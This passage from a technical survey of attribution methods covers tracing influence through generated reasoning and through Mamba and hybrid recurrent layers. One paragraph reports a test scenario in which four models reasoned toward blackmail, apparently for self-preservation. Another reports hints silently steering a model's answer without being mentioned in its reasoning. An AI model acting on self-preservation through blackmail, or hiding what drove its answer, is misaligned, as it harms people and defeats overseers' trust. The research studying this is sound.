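### What the test leaves open

For the token that contained the answer, the best route was a single jump to the answer position in 94% to 100% of prompts, depending on the dataset. On the artificial tasks, this jump usually occurred at layer 20 of 28 in both 1.7-billion-parameter models. Jin and colleagues offer this layer as a hypothesis and did not test it by blocking the read.

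The scoring rule favours single jumps. Staying at the same position adds a resistance of only 1 to 2 per layer, while a jump adds 2 divided by the attention weight. A direct read with a weight of 0.05 has a resistance of 40, so a two-jump route can match that only if its weights are around 0.1 each. The tasks also favour direct reads, because the model has to copy the answer from the prompt. The figure is therefore weak evidence that information generally travels in one jump.

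No prompt was longer than 307 tokens, every answer was a single token, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. The number of paths grows with sequence length and model depth, so the bias of all-path scores could differ in larger models. Longer answers would also add paths through the model's own output.

Jin and colleagues also tested only the standard versions of rollout and flow. They did not try a position correction such as the one Metzger and colleagues developed for flow, or a rollout that uses Herasimchyk and colleagues' measured residual shares. The results are therefore evidence against summing uncorrected positive weights, but not against every score that includes all paths. A gradient also sums over every path, but its terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. Gradient times input also did poorly, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.33 on the artificial tasks, though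 other weaknesses of gradients could explain this.

A better way of combining routes would still miss influence that acts through keys. In "river: M", the word "river" may matter because it makes the letter's key match the question, as in an induction head. The graph includes the attention weights that result from this match but not how they depend on "river", so RIFT can credit the word only as if its content had travelled along the edges. Chowdhury's theory also leaves out this influence. That is justified for an untrained model, where attention hardly depends on content, but in a trained model that retrieves facts from its prompt, influence through keys can determine the answer.

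## Tracing answers back through generated reasoning, 2025 and 2026

A model that answers with a single token can use its prompt only through the paths between its layers. A longer answer adds another kind of path, because the model reads each token it has written when it writes the next ones. If a prompt says that Tom has 5 apples and the model's reasoning begins "Tom has 5", the later step "5 + 3 = 8" can take the 5 from the reasoning without reading the prompt again. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so most of the text before an answer may be the model's own.

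A generated position affects later tokens through both the content that attention has copied there and the word itself, which the model usually picks at random according to its probabilities. A small change to the prompt may leave every word the same, or it may switch one word and change the text that follows. Gradients do not pass through this choice.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether a hint can influence a model's answer through the text of its reasoning alone. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They picked 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from each question, pasted in openings of different lengths from the original reasoning, and had the model continue from each one 100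 times.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more of the reasoning, and the rise was usually gradual. The model had no access to the hint in these runs, so only the pasted text could have carried the hint's influence. However, all 40 texts argued for the hinted answer, and any such argument is likely to push a model towards it. Measuring how much of the hint's effect travels through the text would require reasoning picked at random from the hinted runs.

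### How reasoning absorbs the credit

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, showed that ordinary attribution finds fewer of the relevant prompt tokens when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Qwen3-8B had to follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through a text, and it answered correctly both with and without reasoning first. The researchers attributed the answer to the earlier tokens and calculated the recovery rate, which is the share of relevant prompt tokens that rank in the top 10% of the prompt by attribution. The rate fell from 26% without reasoning to below 10% with it. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution when the reasoning was short and over 90% when it was long.

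A random ranking would also recover about 10%, so the scores had become useless for finding the source. The loss of credit alone cannot explain this. The ranking left out the reasoning tokens, and taking the same proportion of credit from every prompt token would not have changed their order. The remaining credit must have gone to the wrong prompt tokens.

Pan and colleagues base this diagnosis on a single example and describe their method inconsistently. In the main text they name AttnLRP, but in the appendix they describe a method that perturbs the input. Attributing the answer to the reasoning is also reasonable, since the answer did depend on it. The scores are incomplete only if the goal is to find where in the prompt the answer came from.

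### CAGE adds up every path through the text

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, proposed a method called CAGE that passes the credit on. It can start from any attribution method that scores earlier tokens or sentences:

1. For each generated token, score all earlier tokens, including generated ones.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that each generated token's scores add up to 1. Put them in a matrix $A$, with one row for each token that receives influence. The rows of prompt tokens contain only zeros.
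3. Add up all paths with the sum that Ameisen and colleagues use for features:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The sum ends by itself because every step goes back to an earlier token.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the model generates $g_1$ and then $g_2$. The token $g_1$ draws 0.9 of its credit from $p_1$ and 0.1 from $p_2$. The token $g_2$ draws 0.05 from $p_1$, 0.15 from $p_2$ and 0.8 from $g_1$. The scores for $g_2$ are then:

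| Prompt token | Direct | Through $g_1$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.77 |
| $p_2$ | 0.15 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.23 |

Direct scores rank $p_2$ three times as high as $p_1$. With all paths included, $p_1$ scores more than three times as high as $p_2$.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scores on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using five underlying attribution methods. Their headline result is an average gain of 40% in coverage on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. Coverage is the share of relevant sentences whose credit is within 50% of an equal share. It more than doubled in some cases where the underlying method replaced words, but fell slightly in three of the eight cases that used gradients. Because coverage is higher when credit is spread evenly, a correct attribution can score lower if the model relied on one sentence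 more than another.

The deletion tests do not have this problem. CAGE beat direct scores in all 120 comparisons, but by smaller margins, averaging 11% on two datasets and 16% on the word problems. Some differences were tiny, such as a RISE score of 0.184 instead of 0.185, where lower is better.

### What normalization and linearity assume

Because each row sums to 1, CAGE always traces the whole answer back to the prompt. Even when the model states a fact recalled from training, the prompt gets all the credit for that sentence. The scores therefore show how credit is divided among parts of the prompt, but not how much the answer depended on the prompt.

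Linearity causes a different error. If the model writes "Ann has 3 apples and Tom has 5" and then uses only Tom's number, CAGE still passes credit back in proportion to everything that influenced the sentence, so the prompt's statement about Ann also receives a share.

Setting negative scores to zero also loses information. If a prompt sentence makes a reasoning step less likely, and that step makes the answer less likely, the two negative effects multiply to a positive one, which is lost when CAGE sets both scores to zero.

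Walker and Ewetz tested these choices on 100 multi-step questions. With an underlying method that replaces sentences, CAGE's RISE score on Qwen3-8B was 0.186, where lower is better. The score rose to 0.212 without normalization and to 0.214 when they also kept negative scores, while direct scores gave about 0.24. On Qwen3-14B, the versions without normalization did about as well as direct scores. When the underlying method combined attention with gradients, the choice hardly mattered, and on Qwen3-8B dropping normalization improved the score slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346.

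Normalization clearly helps with some underlying scores, mainly because the sums can otherwise grow very large. There is much less evidence for discarding negative scores, because Walker and Ewetz kept them only in the version without normalization and did not test a version that kept the scores' signs but limited their size.

### FlashTrace explains many tokens at once

CAGE needs scores for every generated token or sentence, which becomes slow for long reasoning. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, explains a whole span of tokens in one pass. Position $i$ contributes $a_{ti}\,f(x_i)$ to an attention head's output at position $t$, where $f(x_i)$ is its transformed value vector. That vector does not depend on $t$, so the contribution to all positions in a span $S$ is

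$$\sum_{t \in S} a_{ti}\, f(x_i) = f(x_i) \sum_{t \in S} a_{ti}$$

The program can add up the attention weights, which are single numbers, and compute each long vector only once. It then uses ALTI's proximity formula to measure how close this combined contribution is to the sum of the span's own vectors.

To get past the reasoning, FlashTrace repeats the pass:

1. Explain the answer's tokens together, which gives every earlier token a share of the credit.
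2. Explain the reasoning tokens together, weighting each by the share it received.
3. Multiply the prompt's new shares by the fraction of credit that the reasoning had received, and add them to the prompt's original shares.

If the prompt receives 10% of the credit in step 1 and 30% in step 2, its total is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.37$. Further hops could trace the remaining 63%, but Pan and colleagues normally stop after one.

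FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds to trace a span of 5,000 tokens, while Information Flow Routes, the fastest alternative, took over 38 minutes. FlashTrace was also better at finding sources. On chains of ten variable assignments, it recovered 51% of the relevant tokens, compared with 17% for AttnLRP and 16% for Information Flow Routes. On MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions, its RISE score was 0.128 against 0.146 for Information Flow Routes, where lower is better.

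The repeated passes don't seem to explain the result on MorehopQA. The RISE score was 0.127 with no repeated passes, and 0.128, 0.130 and 0.133 with one, two and three. Pan and colleagues write that the first hop significantly improves faithfulness, but the only evidence is a small drop in the MAS score, from 0.209 to 0.205. They did not report the same comparison for the variable chains, where tracing through the reasoning should matter more.

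Tracing every reasoning token separately did better, at 0.116, but took 11.2 seconds per example instead of 0.72. Following the reasoning may therefore help more than the hop counts suggest, and FlashTrace may lose some of that benefit by merging thousands of tokens into one target.

### VTRACE and images

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, returned to adding up all paths, this time for models that reason about images. Their method, VTRACE, first subtracts the average content of image tokens or of prompt-text tokens. It then scores the edge between two tokens by how well the content copied from the earlier one aligns with the total change that attention makes at the later one, keeps only positive scores, and divides them all by the largest. Like CAGE, it adds up all paths, but it multiplies a path of $n$ edges by $\gamma^n$, so a $\gamma$ below 1 would discount longer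 paths. In their tests, the best $\gamma$ depended on how the edges were measured. For VTRACE's own edges it was 1, which is the default, so a path loses strength only through its own weak edges. For edges from Information Flow Routes it was about 0.5.

CAGE makes each token's incoming credit add up to 1, but VTRACE does not. To compare image patches with words, VTRACE blanks out the image alone, the text alone, and both together, measures how much less likely the response becomes each time, and rescales the image scores accordingly.

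In one example, a police officer's cap supported the answer through several words of the reasoning. The relevant patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct score, 51st by its strongest path, and 2nd by the sum of all paths. RIFT's results on short prompts had instead favoured the strongest path over the sum, but one chosen example is weak evidence against them.

Across six benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues got much better average scores when they included longer paths as well as direct edges. When they started with a masked input and restored the highest-ranked tokens first, average recovery was 0.610 with all paths and 0.470 with direct edges only. When they removed tokens instead, the scores were 0.187 and 0.273, where lower is better.

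### Does the position bias return?

Early tokens have more paths through the layers to the output, which inflates their rollout scores. Generated text adds more paths, but the effect depends on where a method starts and ends paths.

In CAGE, a path stops at the first prompt token it reaches. Every prompt token can directly influence every generated token, so all prompt tokens have the same number of paths to the answer. If CAGE divided each generated token's credit equally among all the tokens before it, every prompt token would score the same.

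Under equal division, a reasoning token at position $k$ of the whole text scores $1/k$, so the 101st token scores about ten times as high as the 1,000th, although the answer draws equally on both. CAGE can therefore favour early reasoning, even if its scores for the prompt are unaffected.

VTRACE also follows paths from one prompt token to another, so early tokens have more paths to the answer. If every edge had weight $w$, the sum of all paths from a token $d$ positions before the answer would be $w(1+w)^{d-1}$, which grows exponentially with distance. But VTRACE multiplies this outgoing credit by 1 plus the credit that the token receives from earlier tokens. With equal edges, that factor is $(1+w)^{r-1}$ for a token at position $r$, and the product is the same at every position. The drawback is that a prompt token receives credit for content it only passed on from earlier tokens.

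Yuan and colleagues measured credit along real edges, which are not equal. When they counted only direct edges, 58% of a generated token's credit went to the 20 tokens before it, but when they counted all paths, 75% went to tokens further back than that. The image, which came first in the prompt, received 0.7% of the answer's credit from direct edges and 8.5% from all paths.

A position bias would shift credit towards early tokens, but so should a correct method if the reasoning draws on the image. Longer paths improved the rankings when Yuan and colleagues tested image patches and question tokens separately, which favours the second explanation. However, they never removed reasoning tokens, so their tests cannot show how much credit should move from the reasoning to the prompt. They also did not include a baseline that ranks tokens purely by position, like the one Jin and colleagues used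 for RIFT.

### Explaining the text or what the model would have written

CAGE, FlashTrace and VTRACE all explain a fixed transcript. Like ContextCite, their deletion tests change the prompt and rescore the original response. In the apple example, if Tom's 5 apples are changed to 6 but the old reasoning is kept, the model will still predict 8 after "5 + 3 =". If it wrote its reasoning again, it would probably answer 9.

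Scoring the whole response catches part of this, because the words "Tom has 5" become less likely, but it can miss changes that matter. Suppose that deleting a prompt sentence lowers the probability of one word from 0.6 to 0.4, and that this word commits the model to a plan. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the average log-probability falls by only 0.0004, but the model would follow the plan in 40% of its attempts instead of 60%. The score can also fall sharply when a deletion makes the original wording unlikely, even though the model would reach the same answer in other words.

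Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of reasoning sentences by letting the model write again. They used 20 solutions to competition mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, averaging 144 sentences each. For every sentence, they proceeded as follows:

1. Keep the text before the sentence and generate 100 new continuations from there.
2. Select those in which the replacement sentence has a different meaning.
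3. Compare their final answers with those of 100 continuations that keep the original sentence.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that reversed an earlier step, changed the answers most. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, had found that calculations mattered most. A calculation changes that forced answer a lot, but the model may have been certain to make the calculation once it had chosen its plan. When the model can continue freely, it makes the same calculation with different wording.

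Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all later attention to a sentence while keeping the text fixed, and measured the change in the model's predictions for each later sentence. Across pairs of sentences, these effects had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, and 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Random variation between samples lowers both figures, but the low agreement still suggests that explaining the fixed text is a poor substitute for seeing what the model would have written.

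They interpret the blocking as a measure of direct effects. It also includes some indirect effects, because the sentences in between lose access to the blocked sentence too and pass on altered vectors. It leaves out any influence that works by changing the words of those intervening sentences.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, with about 14,400 continuations for an average solution. It also leaves the prompt unchanged, so it ranks reasoning sentences, not prompt tokens. Ranking prompt tokens this way would require generating new reasoning for every changed prompt.

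Removing a sentence once may not be enough either, because the model can state the same idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. They studied a test scenario in which four models wrote reasoning that led to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A single round of resampling had shown little difference between the types of sentence.

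When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, or sentences from another context, into the models' reasoning, the models' decisions changed little. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Inserting text the model would not have written can therefore make its reasoning look less influential than it is.

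## State-space and linear-attention models: tracing influence through a memory state, from 2024

A transformer stores a key and a value for every token it has processed, including its own reasoning, so memory use and the computation per new token grow with the length of the text. A recurrent model avoids this growth because its state has a fixed size. However, everything the model stores must share that limited space, which makes exact retrieval difficult, as Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) explain in *Gated DeltaNet-2*.

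Many recent models therefore combine recurrent layers with standard attention. *STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi-Linear among these hybrids. In another, Nemotron-H, only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between positions use attention (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, *The Key Handoff*, 2026), so its attention weights do not show how information moves through the other 24.

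### Mamba's hidden attention

Mamba is the best-known state-space model, a kind of recurrent network with roots in control theory. It processes each number in a token's vector, called a channel, separately. For one channel, the layer updates a small state $h_t$ and reads an output $y_t$ from it:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $A_t$ contains decay factors between 0 and 1, $B_t$ controls what the token writes, and $C_t$ controls what the layer reads. All three depend on the current token. In an LSTM, the gates also depend on the previous state, but in Mamba they do not, so the recurrence unrolls into a simple sum. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write it as

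$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde\alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_{ij} = C_i \left( A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1} \right) B_j$$

This has the same form as the output of an attention head. The weight of token $j$ on output $i$ is the product of a write at $j$, all the decays in between, and a read at $i$. A decay of 0.99 per token leaves 0.37 of the original write after 100 tokens. If one of those tokens has a decay of 0.1 instead, only 0.037 is left. The decays act like an LSTM's forget gates, and a long product of them can also cause vanishing gradients.

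Unrolling also represents a chain of updates as a direct edge. For example, information from token 1 reaches token 100 through 99 updates in the recurrence, but the hidden attention matrix shows this influence as one edge.

Hidden attention weights differ from ordinary ones in sign and number. No softmax forces them to be positive or to add up to 1. The decays are positive, but the write and the read can each have either sign. If a token writes with 0.5, half of that survives, and the later position reads with −2, the weight is −0.5. Each channel also has its own matrix, and every number in the channel's state contributes a separate part to it. A small vision version of Mamba has 384 channels, while a comparable transformer has 3 heads per layer. Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer has about $100N$ times as many matrices as a transformer layer, where $N$ is the number of values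 in each channel's state. They average over the channels before computing rollout, so positive and negative weights can cancel.

The matrices omit several parts of the layer. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, and the SiLU activation function transforms the result. After the recurrence, the layer multiplies the output by a gate. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) included most of these parts in the matrices, which improved the attributions, and extended the approach to other recurrent models such as RWKV.

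Ali and colleagues tested rollout on image classifiers by blacking out pixels in order of their scores. When they removed the highest-scoring pixels first, average accuracy was 18.8% for Mamba and 20.6% for a transformer (lower is better). When they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, accuracy was 41.9% and 43.5% (higher is better). They warn against using such figures to compare models, since Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out areas. The results suggest that rollout is about as useful for Mamba as for transformers, but this is only weak support for the method, given its record on language models.

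### MambaLRP

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted relevance propagation to Mamba. They started from gradient times input and looked for places where the total relevance changed on its way back through a layer. They found three and corrected each by treating part of the computation as constant:

1. SiLU multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. They hold that factor fixed.
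2. In the recurrence, $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input. They hold all three fixed, so relevance passes only through the stored content.
3. The output gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so gradient times input counts the result twice. If both equal $x$ and $x = 3$, the output is 9, but the gradient is 6 and the score is 18. They treat half of the product as constant, which brings the score back to 9.

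The method takes one forward and one backward pass. The table shows the deletion gap, the measure used above for AttnLRP. A larger gap is better.

| Method | Movie reviews, Mamba-1.4B | Movie reviews, Mamba-2.8B | Images, vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.106 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × input | −0.106 | −0.043 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.322 | 1.217 |
| Rollout of hidden attention | 0.431 | 0.452 | 2.427 |
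| Hidden attention × gradient | 0.626 | 0.341 | 2.676 |
| Relevance propagation with older rules | 0.961 | 0.820 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.248 | 1.157 | 4.715 |

Gradient times input did no better than chance. Most of MambaLRP's advantage over it came from the second correction. Without that correction, the gap on images fell from 4.715 to 0.144. Leaving out either of the other corrections lowered it only to 4.022 or 4.618.

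Holding the decays fixed, like holding an LSTM's gates fixed, gives a token no credit for preserving or clearing the memory of another token. These tests all use classification, so they would hardly reveal the omission.

### LaTIM

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, instead work forwards, writing each position's output as a sum of vectors, one for each earlier token. They score these vectors by length or by ALTI's nearness formula, as researchers had done for attention.

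SiLU prevents an exact decomposition into token contributions because it is nonlinear and acts after the convolution has mixed several tokens. It turns 1 into 0.73 and 2 into 1.76, so applying it separately to two contributions of 1 gives a total of 1.46 instead of 1.76. LaTIM uses this approximation, and in a 48-layer model the error grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last. To test whether the error mattered, Pitorro and Treviso retrained a Mamba-2 model without SiLU, which makes the decomposition exact. Translation quality and agreement with word alignments hardly changed.

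One test used small models trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens, where each copied token should depend on the matching token in the original or its immediate neighbours. Average precision, which is 1 when all the expected pairs rank first, was 0.41 for LaTIM's length scores on Mamba-1, 0.36 for hidden attention and 0.22 for MambaLRP. On Mamba-2, LaTIM reached 0.86 and hidden attention 0.49. The test compared the scores with the pattern the task implies and did not measure the effect of changing tokens, although Pitorro and Treviso call it an evaluation of faithfulness.

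On German-to-English translation, MambaLRP did better than the version of LaTIM that combines all layers, with an alignment error of 0.47 compared with 0.69 in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-1 model. LaTIM's length scores reached 0.44, but only in their best layer, and a user without reference alignments would not know which layer that is.

### Blocking edges in Mamba

Hidden attention also lets researchers block a chosen edge by setting $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ to zero. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues used this in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) to repeat Geva and colleagues' experiments on factual recall. They selected 672 facts that all their main models completed correctly, then blocked the last position's reads over windows of nine layers.

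Blocking the subject of the sentence in later-middle layers clearly reduced the probability of the correct answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. GPT-2 depended on the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", mainly in very early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them only in later ones. Llama 3 and Mistral behaved like GPT-2, so the difference probably comes from the architecture.

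Endy and colleagues also grouped Mamba's features by how fast they decay. Blocking the slowest-decaying third at the subject had about the same effect as blocking all the features, while blocking the fastest-decaying third had almost no effect. This is direct evidence that the slowest-decaying features carry facts across the sentence.

Knockout has an advantage in Mamba because no softmax increases the remaining weights when an edge is removed. But the convolution can still carry a token's content to the next few positions, where the last position can read it. In Mamba-1, preventing the last position from reading itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. Endy and colleagues do not explain this result. A knockout can put a model into a state it never reaches in normal use, which can make such results hard to interpret.

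### A first-token sink

Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues reported an attention sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (November 2026). They sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer and counted those in which the first token's score exceeded 0.3. The share of these channels grew with depth, and in the last layers the first token dominated nearly all the others.

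This is surprising because decay should weaken the oldest token most, and because a common explanation of sinks in transformers, that softmax forces a head to put its attention weight somewhere, does not apply to Mamba. Nguyen and colleagues offer another explanation. They model a deep stack of Mamba layers as a continuous process and prove that, from almost any starting point, the vectors of later tokens converge to the direction of the first token's vector or its exact opposite. The proof describes a simplified model, since it assumes that all channels decay at the same rate and that the layers' parameters are constant or approach fixed values with depth.

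The finding seems to conflict with the knockout experiments. Endy and colleagues found a strong bias towards the first position in GPT-2 but not in the state-space models they tested, which included Falcon-Mamba. Both results can be right if the large weights carry little useful content, as with sinks in transformers. Hidden attention weights leave out the output gate and the size of the content, so they are not enough to determine whether this is the case.

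### Memory and attention in hybrid models

In a hybrid model, information can pass through both kinds of layer before the model answers. Kale and colleagues studied this with questions that need two lookups. For example, the model must answer where the ball is, given that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. The second lookup depends on Alice's name, which is not in the question.

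To find out what the last position holds at each layer, researchers took its vector from a prompt where Alice is in the office and inserted it into one where Alice is in the garden. If the vector already contained the answer, the model should shift towards "office". If it contained the name, the model should look up Alice in the new prompt and shift towards "garden". A shift towards a third place would indicate that the vector recorded only the fact's position in the list.

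In Nemotron-H, the shift towards "garden" grew until layer 40, the model's last attention layer, after which the shift towards "office" replaced it. Attention layers accounted for 95% of the rise in "office". The recurrent layers had carried the name there. When Kale and colleagues replaced some of the recurrent layers' outputs with outputs from a prompt about Bob, part of the lookup moved to Bob's location.

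The recurrent layers can also retrieve facts. After the last attention layer, Kale and colleagues replaced the recurrent memory with one from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrid models, this multiplied the odds of Alice's new location by 1.3 to 2.7. In Nemotron-H, swapping two people irrelevant to the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. Swapping Alice and Bob usually did not change the model's top answer, because attention had already made the original location much more likely. Nemotron-H showed no such effect on the odds when the prompts used room numbers instead of places.

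### How Gated DeltaNet overwrites a fact

In Mamba, a stored fact fades at a rate that does not depend on whether later tokens concern the same thing. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh's *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced a layer that can also replace one particular fact. Several of the Qwen hybrids use it. Its memory is a matrix $S_t$ that links keys to values, and each token updates it as follows:

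$$S_t = \alpha_t \left( I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top \right) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

The gate $\alpha_t$ decays the whole memory. The gate $\beta_t$ controls an edit that replaces what the memory holds under the key $k_t$ with the value $v_t$. The layer reads the memory with a query $q_t$, which gives $S_t^\top q_t$.

Suppose the memory stores an old value under one key, and a later token writes a new value under its own key, with $\beta_t = 1$ and no decay. Both keys have length 1, so their dot product measures their similarity. The table shows what a query for the old key returns after the write.

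| Similarity of the two keys | Old value remaining | New value mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same key) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 1 | 0 |

An early token's influence on the output therefore depends on which keys come between them. If a prompt gives Anna's code as red and later as blue, the second statement can erase the first. Deleting the second statement would then remove "blue" and restore "red".

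Unrolling this recurrence again gives one weight for each earlier token, but with a product of matrices where Mamba has a product of decays:

$$\beta_j\; q_t^\top \left[\, \prod_{r=j+1}^{t} \alpha_r \left( I - \beta_r k_r k_r^\top \right) \right] k_j$$

The factors for later tokens are on the left. An intermediate token $r$ can reduce the weight of token $j$ without contributing any useful content, and a method that holds these factors fixed does not attribute this reduction to $r$.

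Yao and colleagues' work on compressing this memory gives an idea of how long its contents last. Storing the memory at low precision adds small rounding errors, which pass through later updates just as stored facts do. An existing error shrinks only when the memory decays or when later writes use similar keys. Across 2,304 heads in Qwen3.8-27B, those with slower decay tended to accumulate larger errors (rank correlation of about 0.80).

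### DeltaTrace

In October 2026, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, proposed an attribution method that follows both attention and Gated DeltaNet layers without holding their weights or gates fixed. Like FlashTrace, the earlier method for explaining long responses, it explains a response whose text stays the same. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the log-probability of the response.
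2. Replace all the prompt tokens to be explained with an end-of-text token, and run the model again. The drop in log-probability is the total to divide among the tokens.
3. Work backwards from the output, as in backpropagation, but replace each derivative with a secant slope, which is the change in an operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input.
4. At each prompt token, multiply the resulting slopes by the change in the token's embedding and add up the products.

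Secant slopes avoid the problem that gradient times input has with flat regions. If a function equals its input up to 1 and then stays flat, its secant slope between 0 and 3 is 1/3. Multiplying that slope by the input change of 3 gives 1, the true effect of removing the input.

When both factors of a product change between two runs, DeltaTrace credits each factor with its own change times the other factor's average over the runs. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 5. The output rises from 0.2 to 3.0, a change of 2.8. The value receives $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$ of that change, and the weight receives $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$. DeltaTrace then traces the weight's share back to the queries and keys, so tokens that direct attention can also receive credit.

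In a Gated DeltaNet layer, DeltaTrace divides the credit for a read between the query and the memory. It then divides the memory's share among the key, value and gates of the latest update and the memory before that update, and repeats this back to the start of the text. The division depends on which run supplies the factors held constant, so DeltaTrace calculates it both ways and averages the two. Because every step preserves the total, the tokens' scores add up exactly to the measured drop. A negative score marks a token that made the response less likely.

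Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace on 13 tasks using Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model. DeltaTrace did better on 9 tasks by RISE, a deletion score, and on 12 by MAS, which also takes into account the sizes of the attribution scores. In the table, which shows some of the tasks, "evidence found" is the share of relevant tokens among the top-ranked 10% of the text, or 30% for the variable chain. For HotpotQA, it is the share of questions for which the top-ranked 30% of the text included every supporting fact.

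| Task | Evidence found: FlashTrace | Evidence found: DeltaTrace | RISE: FlashTrace | RISE: DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys | 52.9% | 71.9% | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Look up 8 keys | 10.7% | 14.6% | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Find 8 values of one key | 22.3% | 26.4% | 0.251 | 0.221 |
| Chain of 10 variable assignments | 81.9% | 94.2% | 0.154 | 0.156 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 58.3% | 95.8% | 0.215 | 0.147 |
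| MATH (mathematics problems) | – | – | 0.378 | 0.264 |

On Qwen3-8B, which uses only attention, DeltaTrace had the best RISE deletion score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace scored better than DeltaTrace on the other three, the tasks that ask for several keys, even though DeltaTrace found more of the relevant text in each. With eight keys, for example, FlashTrace scored 0.352 and DeltaTrace 0.429 (lower is better). In a comparison on 16 examples, the two methods took about the same time, 11.4 seconds for DeltaTrace and 12.2 for FlashTrace.

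The deletion tests give DeltaTrace an advantage because they replace tokens with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses in its second run, so they measure almost the same change that the method divides among the tokens. Basu and Chakraborty's results suggest that removing text in another way could produce a different ranking. DeltaTrace's scores add up exactly, but this does not prove they are faithful, because they account for removing all the tokens together and may not match the effect of removing any one of them. Qwen3.5-9B contains both kinds of layer, so its results do not show how accurately DeltaTrace follows influence through the recurrent memory alone.
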